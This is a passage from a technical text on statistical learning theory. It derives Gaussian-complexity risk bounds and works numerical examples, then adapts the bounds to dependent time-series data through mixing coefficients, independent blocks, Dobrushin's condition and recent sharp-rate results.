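Gaussian complexity describes a class of predictors and a set of inputs. To turn it into a limit on risk, we need some assumptions. Suppose an analyst has $n$ pairs $(X_i, Y_i)$ of inputs and targets, drawn independently from one unknown distribution. The loss $\ell(y, a)$ of predicting $a$ when the outcome is $y$ lies between 0 and the loss cap $M$, and it changes at most $c$ times as fast as the prediction. The analyst fixes the class $\mathcal F$ before looking at the data. Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every predictor $f$ in the class satisfies

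$$R(f) \le \hat R_n(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;c\;\hat G_n^{\,s}(\mathcal F) + 3M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The second term on the right is the complexity term and the third is the confidence term.

### The worst gap over the class

For a single predictor chosen in advance, the training error is an average of $n$ independent losses, and its mean is the risk. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the risk exceeds the training error by at most $M\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. With 10,000 observations, $M = 1$ and 95 percent confidence, the excess is at most 0.012.

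Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to a fitted predictor, because fitting favors predictors whose training error happens to be low. In *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory*, Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi give the extreme case of a classifier that outputs the correct label at every observed input and the wrong label everywhere else. If no input ever repeats, its training error is 0 and its risk is 1. The bound holds on nearly all samples for any one such classifier fixed in advance, but every sample has its own classifier for which the bound fails.

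The way around this is to bound the worst gap over the whole class,

$$\Phi = \sup_{f \in \mathcal F}\big(R(f) - \hat R_n(f)\big).$$

The gap of the fitted predictor cannot exceed $\Phi$, however the analyst chose the predictor. For a class of $N$ predictors, we can add up the $N$ probabilities of failure, which replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ in Hoeffding's inequality with $\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)$. With 1,000 predictors, the margin rises from 0.012 to 0.022. This method gives no bound for an infinite class, and its margin is the same for 1,000 nearly identical predictors as for 1,000 very different ones. The complexity approach instead shows that $\Phi$ stays close to its mean, and then bounds the mean.

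### McDiarmid's inequality

Let $F$ be a function of $n$ independent variables $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$, and suppose that replacing $Z_i$ alone never changes $F$ by more than $b_i$. McDiarmid's inequality states that, for every $t > 0$,

$$P\big(F - \mathbb E[F] \ge t\big) \le e^{-2t^2/S}, \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^n b_i^2.$$

1. Reveal the variables one at a time, and after each one work out the expected final value of $F$ given what has appeared so far. This expected value starts at $\mathbb E[F]$ and ends at $F$.
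2. The variables are independent, so seeing $Z_i$ does not change the distribution of those still to come. The $i$-th move of the expected value therefore averages zero and stays within an interval of length $b_i$.
3. If a variable $D$ averages zero and stays within an interval of length $b$, then $\mathbb E[e^{\lambda D}] \le e^{\lambda^2 b^2/8}$. Combining the $n$ moves gives $\mathbb E[e^{\lambda(F - \mathbb E[F])}] \le e^{\lambda^2 S/8}$.
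4. The probability that $F - \mathbb E[F]$ reaches $t$ is at most $e^{-\lambda t}$ times this average. Taking $\lambda = 4t/S$ gives the result.

For the worst gap, each $Z_i$ is a pair $(X_i, Y_i)$. Replacing one pair changes one of the $n$ losses in each training error, and a loss can change by at most $M$. Every training error thus moves by at most $M/n$ while the risks stay the same, so $\Phi$ moves by at most $M/n$ and $S = M^2/n$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

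$$\Phi \le \mathbb E[\Phi] + M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The last term is the same as for a single predictor. A larger class can have a larger average gap, but the gap doesn't fluctuate more around that average.

### Symmetrization

The average $\mathbb E[\Phi]$ still involves the unknown risks. Symmetrization replaces them with averages over a second sample, $Z_1', \dots, Z_n'$, drawn independently from the same distribution. This "ghost sample" is hypothetical and drops out before the end of the proof. We write $h_f(Z)$ for the loss of predictor $f$ on the pair $Z$, and $\mathcal H$ for the class of these loss functions.

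1. The risk of $f$ is its average loss on the ghost sample, averaged over all ghost samples. A supremum of averages is at most the average of the suprema, so

$$\mathbb E[\Phi] \le \mathbb E\left[\sup_{f}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(h_f(Z_i') - h_f(Z_i)\big)\right].$$

2. Toss a fair coin for each $i$, and exchange $Z_i$ with $Z_i'$ if it comes up tails. Both have the same distribution and are independent of everything else, so the exchange leaves the average unchanged. It reverses the sign of the $i$-th difference, so we can multiply that difference by a random sign $\sigma_i$.
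3. The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, so we can separate the ghost sample from the real one. The two parts have the same average, because $-\sigma_i$ has the same distribution as $\sigma_i$. Therefore

$$\mathbb E[\Phi] \le \mathbb E\left[\sup_f\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i h_f(Z_i)\right] = R_n^{\,s}(\mathcal H).$$

The right-hand side is the signed Rademacher complexity of the loss class.

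Symmetrization can lose a factor of two, as a simple case shows. Suppose each observation $z$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the predictor with parameter $\theta$, between −1 and 1, has loss $(1 + \theta z)/2$. Every predictor has risk one half, and the worst gap is half the absolute value of the sample mean, which averages about $0.40/\sqrt n$. The symmetrized quantity averages about $0.80/\sqrt n$.

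The bound can't be much looser than that. For losses of 0 or 1, Bousquet and colleagues state that the largest gap between training error and risk, in either direction, averages at least $\frac14 R_n^{\,s}(\mathcal H) - \frac{1}{2\sqrt n}$, with the complexity measured on the $2/n$ scale. So a class whose losses correlate strongly with random signs does contain predictors whose training error is misleading.

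### From random signs to normal noise

The earlier proof that Rademacher complexity is at most $\sqrt{\pi/2}$ times Gaussian complexity also works without the absolute value bars, so

$$R_n^{\,s}(\mathcal H) \le \sqrt{\frac\pi2}\;G_n^{\,s}(\mathcal H).$$

This step raises the complexity term by about 25 percent when the two complexities are nearly equal, and by more for classes whose Gaussian complexity is larger. The ratio between the two can grow slowly with the sample size.

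### Contraction: from losses to predictions

The bound now contains the complexity of the losses, but the formulas and simulations of the previous two sections give the complexity of the predictions. Contraction connects them. It extends the rule from the previous section that passing every prediction through a function of limited slope multiplies the signed complexity by at most that slope. The loss also depends on the target, so the function differs from one observation to the next, but the same argument applies. Hold the data fixed, and for each predictor $f$ define

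$$V_f = \sum_{i=1}^n g_i\,\ell(Y_i, f(X_i)), \qquad W_f = c\sum_{i=1}^n g_i f(X_i),$$

where the $g_i$ are independent standard normal variables. The loss changes at most $c$ times as fast as the prediction, so no two $V$ variables are further apart than the corresponding $W$ variables. By the Sudakov–Fernique inequality, the largest $V$ is on average no larger than the largest $W$, and multiplying by $2/n$ gives

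$$\hat G_n^{\,s}(\mathcal H) \le c\,\hat G_n^{\,s}(\mathcal F).$$

The targets $Y_i$ have dropped out, and the right-hand side depends only on the inputs.

The same rule holds for random signs, with the same factor. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, prove it by replacing one loss at a time with the prediction, averaging over that observation's sign at each step. Maurer (2016), in *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities*, extends the rule to losses that depend on several predictions at once. The order of the last two steps does not change the constant. Follain and Bach (2023), in *Nonparametric Linear Feature Learning in Regression Through Regularisation*, contract first and then pass to normal noise, and also get $\sqrt{\pi/2}\,c$.

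**The value of $c$.** Squared error has no finite $c$, because its slope grows with the size of the error. The capped version, $\min\{(y-a)^2, M\}$, has slope $2|y - a|$ while the error is below $\sqrt M$ and slope 0 beyond that, so $c = 2\sqrt M$. The units are consistent, since $\sqrt M$ and the Gaussian complexity are both in the units of the predictions and their product is in squared units, like the loss. If the data and the predictions are bounded, the slope is bounded too and we don't need a cap.

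For classifiers with outputs 1 and −1, the loss that counts errors equals $(1 - ya)/2$, so $c = \frac12$. For a classifier that takes the sign of a real-valued score, the error count jumps at zero, so no finite $c$ works. The usual remedy is a ramp loss, which equals 1 if the score has the wrong sign and falls linearly to 0 as the score moves in the right direction to a chosen margin $\gamma$. This loss is never smaller than the error count, and it has $c = 1/\gamma$. For linear scores with inputs and weight vectors of length at most 1, Bandeira and colleagues obtain a complexity term of $2/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ using random signs. With 10,000 observations and $\gamma = 0.1$ this term is 0.2, so a classifier with an average ramp loss of 5 percent has an error rate of at most 29 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

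With absolute value bars inside the supremum, contraction requires the loss to be 0 when the prediction is 0, and the factor increases from $c$ to $2c$. Adding the zero function to the class makes the largest $V$ and the largest $-V$ both at least 0, so the largest $|V|$ is at most their sum. By symmetry, the two have the same average, which is at most the average of the largest $W$. The average of the largest $|V|$ is therefore at most twice the average of the largest $W$.

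If the loss is not 0 at a prediction of 0, the absolute version has no such rule. For example, if a class contains only the zero function and every target is 1, the class has complexity 0, but with 10,000 observations the class of squared losses has absolute complexity 0.016. Bartlett and Mendelson therefore subtract the loss of predicting 0 from every loss before applying contraction, which enlarges their confidence term.

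The derivation above does not need the bars, so the right factor is $c$. McDonald and colleagues say to multiply the complexity by $2c$, but the constant in their theorem's bound for autoregressions of order two and higher corresponds to $c = 2\sqrt M$ without the extra 2.

### The expected and the empirical form

Putting the steps together gives the expected form of the bound. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every $f$ in the class satisfies

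$$R(f) \le \hat R_n(f) + \sqrt{\frac\pi2}\;c\;G_n^{\,s}(\mathcal F) + M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Computing $G_n^{\,s}(\mathcal F)$ exactly requires the unknown distribution of the inputs.

The empirical form, given at the start of the section, contains only quantities that the analyst can observe or simulate. To derive it, we apply McDiarmid's inequality again, this time to the empirical Rademacher complexity of the loss class. Replacing one observation changes one term in the sum by at most $M$, and the factor in front is $2/n$, so the complexity changes by at most $2M/n$. Allow each use of the inequality to fail with probability $\delta/2$:

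- The worst gap exceeds its mean by at most $M\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$.
- The expected complexity exceeds the empirical one by at most $2M\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$.

Together these make $3M\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$. The step to normal noise and the contraction hold for any fixed sample, so they then bound the empirical Rademacher complexity of the losses in terms of the empirical Gaussian complexity of the predictions. If the analyst estimates that complexity by simulation, any simulation error enters the bound multiplied by $\sqrt{\pi/2}\,c$.

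For $M = 1$, Bousquet and colleagues write the confidence term of the empirical form as $\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)/n}$, which corresponds to a factor of 2. But adding up the steps of their proof gives a factor of 3, which is also what Bandeira and colleagues give.

Applying McDiarmid's inequality only once, to $\Phi$ minus the empirical Rademacher complexity of the losses, tightens the bound slightly. This difference has mean at most 0 by symmetrization, and it changes by at most $3M/n$ when one observation changes. The confidence term becomes $3M\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, with $1/\delta$ in place of $2/\delta$.

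Both forms hold for every predictor in the class at once, so they apply whether the analyst found the predictor by least squares, by a search that stopped early, or by hand.

### A worked example

This example uses 10,000 observations of ten features that are uncorrelated on the sample and each have average square 1. The predictors are linear, with a weight vector of length at most 1. The loss is squared error capped at $M = 1$, and the confidence level is 95 percent, so $\delta = 0.05$.

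1. From the exact formula for this class, the Gaussian complexity is $\frac{2}{\sqrt n}\,\mathbb E[\chi_{10}] = 0.02 \times 3.084 = 0.0617$.
2. The loss changes at most $c = 2\sqrt M = 2$ times as fast as the prediction.
3. The complexity term is $1.2533 \times 2 \times 0.0617 = 0.155$.
4. The confidence term is $3\sqrt{\ln(40)/20{,}000} = 0.041$.

With 95 percent confidence, every predictor in the class has a risk at most 0.195 above its training error, so a fitted predictor with a training error of 0.30 has a risk of at most 0.495.

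The table compares this result with other versions of the bound for the same problem. Every row except the first uses the trace bound for the complexity, which holds for both random signs and normal noise. The expected forms also assume that the analyst knows the population average of the inputs' squared length, which is 10.

| Version | Complexity term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
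| Empirical, normal noise | 0.155 | 0.041 | 0.195 |
| Empirical, random signs | 0.126 | 0.041 | 0.167 |
| Expected, normal noise | 0.159 | 0.012 | 0.171 |
| Expected, random signs | 0.126 | 0.012 | 0.139 |
| Bartlett and Mendelson, absolute version | 0.253 | 0.054 | 0.307 |

Random signs give a smaller total here because the trace bound applies to them directly, which avoids the factor of 1.25. The last row is larger because contraction has an extra factor of 2 and because subtracting the loss of predicting 0 increases the confidence term.

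Even the smallest of these totals is far above the usual gap between training error and risk. For a regression with ten weights, 10,000 observations and noise variance 0.3, the formulas for fixed inputs give an average gap of $2 \times 0.3 \times 10/10{,}000 = 0.0006$, if we ignore the cap. The bound is larger because it has to hold for every distribution of the data and for the worst member of the class, which may have much larger losses than the fitted predictor. Both of its terms shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, while the average gap shrinks like $1/n$. Reducing the total from 0.195 to 0.05 would take about 153,000 observations.

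The complexity term grows like $\sqrt M$ with the cap $M$, and the confidence term grows like $M$. Lowering the cap to 0.25 reduces the total to 0.087, but that is 35 percent of the largest possible loss, compared with 20 percent before. With a cap below about 0.026, the total exceeds the cap and the bound is useless.

The bound also limits the estimation error, the difference between the risk of the fitted predictor $\hat f$ and that of $f^*$, the best predictor in the class. If $\hat f$ has the lowest capped training error, then

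$$R(\hat f) - R(f^*) \le \big[R(\hat f) - \hat R_n(\hat f)\big] + \big[\hat R_n(f^*) - R(f^*)\big].$$

The worst gap bounds the first bracket, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the second because $f^*$ does not depend on the sample. In the example, using the version that applies McDiarmid's inequality once and allowing each bracket's bound a 2.5 percent chance of failure, the estimation error is at most $0.155 + 0.041 + 0.014$, or about 0.21.

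### What each assumption does

*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) proves the random-sign version of the bound in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A formal proof has to state all its assumptions, and this one requires independent and identically distributed observations for symmetrization but only independence for McDiarmid's inequality.

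The theorem also needs two conditions that textbooks often leave out. Predictions must vary continuously with the parameters, and some countable set of parameter values must come arbitrarily close to all the others. Without these conditions, the supremum over an uncountable class may not be a random variable, in which case its probabilities and averages are undefined. Linear predictors satisfy both conditions.

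The class must be fixed before the analyst sees the data. Suppose an analyst instead looks at the data and then declares a class whose only member is the classifier that gives the correct label at the observed inputs and the wrong one elsewhere. A class with one member has signed complexity 0, and the training error is also 0, so with 10,000 observations the bound would limit the risk to 0.041. The true risk is 1. The proof fails because replacing one observation now changes the class, so the worst gap can move by much more than $M/n$. The cap $M$ and the margin $\gamma$ of a ramp loss must also be chosen before seeing the data.

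McDiarmid's inequality requires a limit on how much one observation can change the result, which a bounded loss provides. For example, a predictor whose loss is one million with probability one in a million and 0 otherwise has a risk of 1, but about 99 percent of samples of 10,000 observations contain no loss and give a training error of 0. Capping the loss restores the guarantee for the capped loss, but the true risk may be higher than the bound if real errors can exceed the cap. Meir and Zhang (2003), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Bayesian Mixture Algorithms*, avoid the cap by assuming conditions on the moments of the functions instead.

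If the observations are independent but their distribution drifts over time, the symmetrization step can still swap each observation with its ghost observation, as long as the two have the same distribution. The bound then applies to the expected loss averaged over the sample period. It gives no guarantee for the next observation, which may come from a different distribution.

Both main steps rely on the rows being independent. Suppose the 10,000 rows consist of 100 different observations, each repeated 100 times. Changing one of the 100 observations changes the training error by up to $M/100$ instead of $M/10{,}000$. Swapping a single row with its ghost also breaks the pattern of repeats, which changes the joint distribution, so the random signs are no longer justified. The correct calculation uses $n = 100$, which raises the complexity term from 0.155 to 1.55 and the confidence term from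 0.041 to 0.41. Since no loss exceeds 1, the bound is then uninformative. Most time series lie between full independence and exact repetition.

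## Correcting the bound for time series

McDiarmid's inequality and symmetrization require independent observations, so the bound in the previous section does not hold for a time series. The usual correction replaces the number of observations $n$ in the bound with a smaller number, the effective sample size.

### Why successive observations are worth fewer

Suppose a series has variance $\sigma^2$ and the correlation between values $k$ steps apart is $\rho^k$, as in a stationary AR(1) process with coefficient $\rho$. For large $n$, the average of $n$ successive values has variance close to

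$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

The average of $n$ independent values with variance $\sigma^2$ has variance $\sigma^2/n$. If values $k$ steps apart in a time series have correlation $\rho^k$, the average of $n$ successive values has a variance of about $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$ when $n$ is large. So $n$ successive values estimate the mean about as precisely as $n(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$ independent ones. With $\rho = 0.5$, 10,000 observations estimate it about as precisely as 3,333 independent ones, because each value partly repeats the one before it.

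This count applies only to the mean of the series. A risk bound must control the average loss of every forecaster in a class, and the correlations between values do not determine how much those averages vary. Daily price changes, for example, are nearly uncorrelated, but large changes tend to follow large changes, so a forecaster's squared errors are correlated. Bounds for dependent data therefore use a measure that covers every kind of dependence.

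### The beta-mixing coefficient

The beta-mixing coefficient $\beta(m)$ measures how much knowledge of the past changes the probabilities of events at least $m$ steps ahead:

$$\beta(m) = \mathbb E\left[\,\sup_A \big|P(A \mid \text{past up to } t) - P(A)\big|\,\right].$$

Here $A$ ranges over all events that depend only on the series from time $t+m$ onward, and the average is over possible pasts. For a stationary series, the choice of $t$ does not matter. The coefficient is 0 if the past and the future beyond the gap are independent. In general, it equals the total variation distance between their joint law and the law they would have if they were independent, that is, the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under the two laws.

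A series is beta-mixing if $\beta(m)$ tends to 0 as the gap grows. The decay may be exponential, like $e^{-cm}$, or algebraic, like $m^{-r}$.

For a Gaussian AR(1) process with coefficient $\rho$, we can work out the coefficient. The future depends on the past only through the latest value, so it is enough to compare $X_t$ with $X_{t+m}$, which are jointly normal with correlation $\rho^m$. Scale both to variance 1. When $\rho^m$ is small, their joint density is about $1 + \rho^m xy$ times the density they would have if independent. The total variation distance is half the average absolute value of $\rho^m xy$ under independence. Since a standard normal variable has average absolute value $\sqrt{2/\pi}$,

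$$\beta(m) \approx \frac{\rho^m}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{\pi} = \frac{\rho^m}{\pi}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$ this is about 0.01 at a gap of 5 and 0.00002 at a gap of 14.

### Independent blocks

Mohri and Rostamizadeh's proof uses a technique that goes back to Sergei Bernstein and that Bin Yu adapted to mixing series. The technique discards enough of the series that the remaining pieces are nearly independent.

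1. Cut $n = 2\mu m$ observations into $2\mu$ consecutive blocks of length $m$. Put the odd-numbered blocks in one group and the even-numbered blocks in another, so that $m$ observations lie between neighboring blocks of the same group.
2. The training error is the average of the training errors on the two groups. The worst gap between risk and training error can therefore exceed a level $\varepsilon$ only if the worst gap on at least one group does. By stationarity both groups have the same law, so the probability is at most twice that for the odd blocks.
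3. Replace the odd blocks with hypothetical blocks that have the same law inside each block but are independent of one another. By a lemma of Yu's, this changes the probability of any event by at most $(\mu-1)\beta(m)$, or one $\beta(m)$ for each space between blocks. With the factor of two from step 2, the cost is $2(\mu-1)\beta(m)$.
4. The hypothetical blocks are $\mu$ independent observations, each with an average loss between 0 and $M$. McDiarmid's inequality and symmetrization apply to them with $\mu$ in place of $n$.
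5. Symmetrization gives each whole block one random sign. The supremum of an average is at most the average of the suprema, so we can replace every block with a single observation from it. What remains is the complexity of the class on $\mu$ independent points.

To get a bound that an analyst can compute, Mohri and Rostamizadeh then replace this complexity with the empirical one on $\mu$ actual observations spaced $2m$ apart. That takes a second use of McDiarmid's inequality and a second replacement of real observations by independent ones. In the normal-noise version of McDonald and colleagues, with the contraction step from the previous section, the result is as follows. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every predictor $f$ in the class satisfies

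$$R(f) \le \hat R_n(f) + \sqrt{\frac\pi2}\;c\;\hat G_\mu^{\,s}(\mathcal F) + 3M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta')}{2\mu}}, \qquad \delta' = \delta - 4(\mu-1)\beta(m),$$

provided that $\delta > 4(\mu-1)\beta(m)$. If the error probability $\delta$ is smaller than that, the replacement uses it all up and the theorem gives no bound. The expected form, which uses the average complexity over samples, needs only $\delta > 2(\mu-1)\beta(m)$.

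The training error still uses all $n$ observations, and only the two penalty terms depend on $\mu$. Longer blocks make $\beta(m)$ smaller but also reduce $\mu$. Even for independent data, where blocks of length 1 suffice, $\mu$ is only $n/2$.

The risk is the average loss over the long run. With independent data, this is also the expected loss on the next observation, whatever the sample looked like. The two can differ when the data are dependent, so a forecaster with low risk may have a high expected loss at the next step if the series has just entered a turbulent period.

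### An example with 10,000 observations

Suppose we have 10,000 values from a Gaussian AR(1) process with coefficient 0.5 and want 95 percent confidence. With $m = 13$ there are 384 blocks in each group, and $4 \times 383 \times \beta(13)$ is 0.060, which exceeds the allowed 0.05. With $m = 14$ there are 357 blocks and the corresponding term is 0.028, which leaves $\delta' = 0.022$. The smallest workable block length is therefore 14, and it gives 357 effective observations, about a tenth of the 3,333 from the formula for the mean.

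For constant forecasts between −1 and 1 and squared error capped at $M = 1$, the complexity term is 0.212 and the confidence term is 0.256, for a total of 0.467. With 10,000 independent observations, the total would be 0.081. Using $m = 15$ makes the confidence term slightly smaller but raises the total to 0.471.

The table repeats the calculation for stronger dependence, again with 10,000 observations and 95 percent confidence.

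| AR(1) coefficient | Smallest workable $m$ | Effective observations in the bound, $\mu$ | Effective observations for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 357 | 3,333 |
| 0.7 | 25 | 200 | 1,765 |
| 0.9 | 71 | 70 | 526 |

Slower decay reduces the effective sample size further. If $\beta(m) = m^{-2}$, the smallest workable block length is 74, which leaves 67 observations. In general, the effective sample size grows in proportion to $n/\ln n$ under exponential mixing and to $n^{r/(r+1)}$ when $\beta(m)$ falls like $m^{-r}$. Mohri and Rostamizadeh's corollary for kernel classifiers gives convergence only for $r > 1$ because it sums the kernel over the whole sample. Their theorem requires summing only over the $\mu$ spaced points, which gives convergence for every $r > 0$.

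These figures assume that each loss depends on a single value of the series, as it does for a constant forecast. The loss of an AR($p$) forecaster depends on the target and the $p$ values before it, so two losses $m$ steps apart involve values only $m - p$ steps apart. The bound therefore uses the mixing coefficient $\beta(m-p)$. In the example with coefficient 0.5, the smallest workable block length is 15 for AR(1) forecasters and 23 for AR(10) forecasters, which leaves 333 and 217 observations. Raising the order therefore shrinks the effective sample as well as enlarging the class.

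### Estimating the mixing coefficients

The bound requires $\beta(m)$, which depends on the unknown law of the series. McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish proposed estimating it with histograms. Their method sorts the values into bins, counts how often each pair of bins occurs $m$ steps apart, and compares these frequencies with the products of the bins' separate frequencies, which are what independence would imply. Half the sum of the absolute differences estimates the total variation distance. According to McDonald and Shalizi (2017), in *Rademacher Complexity of Stationary Sequences*, the estimator converges almost as fast as an estimator of a single parameter, but nobody had derived a risk bound that uses estimated coefficients in place of the true ones.

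The bound needs values of $\beta$ that are too small to estimate directly. With ten equally likely bins and 10,000 pairs, chance differences alone produce an estimate of about 0.036 even when the values are independent. In the example, the true coefficient falls below that after a gap of three steps, but the bound uses a value of 0.00002 at a gap of 14. So the analyst has to measure the dependence at short gaps and extrapolate under an assumed rate of decay.

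A wrong extrapolation can void the guarantee. If the analyst assumes an AR(1) coefficient of 0.5 and uses $m = 14$, but the true coefficient is 0.7, then $4(\mu-1)\beta(m)$ is about 3, which is larger than any error probability can be.

### An attempt to do without mixing

McDonald and Shalizi tried to remove the mixing coefficients, but their result is false as stated. They claim that for any stationary series, the worst gap is on average at most the ordinary Rademacher complexity of the losses on all $n$ observations. They then derive a risk bound with the confidence term $12M\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/n}$, which would avoid blocking.

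Suppose a series starts at 0 or 1 with equal probability and then switches to the other value with probability one in a million at each step. One forecaster always predicts 0 and another always predicts 1. With squared error, both have a risk of 0.5. In 99 percent of samples of 10,000 observations the series never switches, so one of the forecasters has a training error of 0. The complexity of the two losses is about 0.008 and the confidence term at 95 percent is 0.294, so the bound would limit that forecaster's risk to about 0.30, although the true risk is 0.5. A larger sample does not fix this, because the gap between risk and training error eventually shrinks at the same $1/\sqrt n$ rate as the bound's margin and stays far larger.

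The error is in the symmetrization step, where the proof compares the series with a copy in which each value is redrawn given the actual past. The copy's average loss is therefore the expected loss at each step given the past, which in this example is nearly 0 for the fitted forecaster. The proof treats this loss as the long-run risk.

The example also shows that no useful margin that depends only on the class, the loss cap, $\delta$ and $n$ can hold for every stationary series, because a stationary series can take longer than the whole sample to leave its starting state. Alexander Rakhlin, Karthik Sridharan and Ambuj Tewari avoid the need for mixing by using a sequential version of Rademacher complexity, designed for an adversary who chooses the data. This complexity is a worst case over all possible data sequences, so an analyst cannot estimate it from the sample.

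### Dobrushin's condition

Roland Dobrushin's condition limits how strongly observations influence one another, without reference to their order in time. The influence of observation $j$ on observation $i$ is the most that the conditional distribution of $i$ given all the others can change, in total variation distance, when only the value of $j$ changes. The condition requires the influences on each observation to add up to less than 1.

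Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from weakly dependent data under Dobrushin's condition*, apply this idea to data from social networks and spatial sensors. Their bound with Gaussian complexity needs a stronger version of the condition, in which a log-ratio of probabilities replaces the total variation distance and the sum $\alpha_{\log}$ must be below one half. The average worst gap is then at most

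$$\frac{C\,G_n(\mathcal F)}{\sqrt{1 - 2\alpha_{\log}}},$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the class of losses, $G_n$ uses all $n$ observations, and $C$ is a constant that they do not specify. Under Dobrushin's condition alone, they prove only that classes of finite VC dimension remain learnable. The algorithm they use selects a small part of the sample and builds the predictor from that part.

The gain over blocking can be large. For a class of VC dimension $d$, Dagan and colleagues construct a series in which $\beta(m)$ falls roughly as $1/m$. To bring the gap below $\varepsilon$, blocking requires a sample of order $d^2/(\delta\varepsilon^4)$, while their bound requires one of order $(d + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$. With $d = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 20 million observations against 1,300, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

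Few forecasting problems qualify, however. If each day in a series of daily rises and falls repeats the previous day's direction with a fixed probability, the series meets the stronger condition only when that probability is between about 38 and 62 percent. A Gaussian AR(1) series meets neither condition, because a large enough change in one value completely shifts the distribution of its neighbors. The rows of an autoregressive forecaster also fail the stronger condition. It requires every combination of rows to have positive probability, but consecutive rows share values, so some combinations are impossible.

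### Heavy-tailed data

The bounds so far require a bounded loss. *Concentration Inequalities for Suprema of Empirical Processes with Dependent Data* instead assumes that the probability of a value beyond $x$ falls at least as fast as $e^{-(x/K)^\alpha}$, for some scale $K$ and some $\alpha > 0$. When $\alpha < 1$, this allows tails heavier than exponential. The proof takes observations at regular spacing, couples each with an independent copy that is close to it on average, and applies Talagrand's chaining to the copies.

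The effective sample size in this result is a number that the analyst chooses. A larger value reduces the complexity terms but increases the error from the coupling, because the observations are closer together. If $\beta(m) \le m^{-\zeta}$ with $\zeta > 4$, the paper sets it to $n^\eta$ with

$$\eta = \frac{\zeta - 4}{\zeta + 2}.$$

For 10,000 observations and $\zeta = 10$, this gives 100 effective observations, and the guarantee holds with probability at least 87 percent. Blocking with a capped loss would leave 1,250 effective observations at 95 percent confidence under the same mixing assumption. The new result is therefore mainly useful when a cap would hide the errors that matter. Its constants appear only in the proofs, so it is easier to use it to establish a rate of convergence than to compute a bound for comparing orders.

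### Squared error without the loss of sample size

Research since 2024 has shown that much of the loss from blocking is avoidable for squared error. Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, trace the loss to the use of inequalities of Hoeffding's type, which depend only on the range of a variable. Bernstein's inequality also uses its variance. Suppose $V_1, \dots, V_n$ average zero, never exceed $b$ in size, and fall into blocks of length $m$ that are independent of one another. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

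$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n V_i \le 2\sqrt{\frac{v\,\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{4bm\ln(1/\delta)}{3n},$$

where $v$ is the variance of a block's sum divided by $m$. The block length multiplies only the second term, which shrinks like $1/n$.

If the variables inside a block are uncorrelated, $v$ is the variance of one of them. With $n = 10{,}000$, $m = 14$, $b = 1$, a variance of 0.05 and 95 percent confidence, the right-hand side is 0.013. If the correlations fall like $0.5^k$, $v$ is at most three times the variance, and the right-hand side is 0.019. Hoeffding's inequality applied to the same blocks gives 0.092 in both cases.

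Extending this to a whole class is harder, because a direct application of Bernstein's inequality to every predictor brings the block length back into the main term. Ziemann and colleagues prevent this by assuming that a predictor close to the best one on average cannot differ from it enormously on rare inputs. Linear regression with light-tailed inputs meets the assumption, as do finite classes. The class must also be convex or contain the true conditional expectation of the target. For a class with $d$ parameters, the average squared difference between the fitted and the best predictor is then of order

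$$\frac{v\,(d + \ln(1/\delta))}{n},$$

plus terms that shrink faster. Here $v$ measures the variance of sums of prediction error times prediction, and the speed of mixing affects only the faster-shrinking terms.

The convex case matters for choosing an order because earlier proofs that avoided blocking required the class to contain the true conditional expectation. An AR(1) class does not contain it when the series is AR(2), so those proofs cover only candidates whose order is high enough. Linear forecasters with a bounded weight norm form a convex class at every order. The new result still does not give a penalty that an analyst can calculate, because $v$ is unknown, the constants are unspecified, and the sample must be large enough for the faster-shrinking terms to be negligible.

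A similar result exists for neural networks. Kohler, Krzyżak and Molinero Römer (2026), in *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data*, study deep networks trained by gradient descent on exponentially mixing data. If the true regression function has $d$ inputs and smoothness $s$ (roughly, the number of derivatives it has), the average squared error shrinks like $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$, up to an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent, where $n$ is the full number of observations. This is essentially the best possible rate for independent data.

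### Tests on temporal networks

Experiments also suggest that blocking counts too few observations. *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* studies convolutional networks that forecast from a window of past values. In one setting with about 18,000 examples, an autocorrelation of 0.8 and a window of 32 values, blocking leaves about 230 observations, or about 390 if the window is ignored. The formula for the mean, $n(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$, gives 2,000.

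The experiments used synthetic autoregressive series and physiological recordings, and matched series by effective sample size, computed with the formula for the mean. The gap between risk and training error scaled as the effective sample size to a power between −0.9 and −1.2, a much faster decrease than the power of −0.5 in the bounds. In some settings, series with stronger dependence had a smaller gap at equal effective size, whereas comparing series of equal length could give the opposite result.

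That finding may be due more to the formula than to any benefit of dependence. Under the formula, a series with autocorrelation 0.8 must be nine times as long to match 2,000 independent observations, so the network trains on nine times as many examples. The formula describes how precisely a series' mean can be estimated, but training error is an average of a forecaster's losses. If a forecaster captures all the dependence in an autoregressive series, its errors are independent, so every observation counts in full toward its training error.

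## Choosing the order by structural risk minimization

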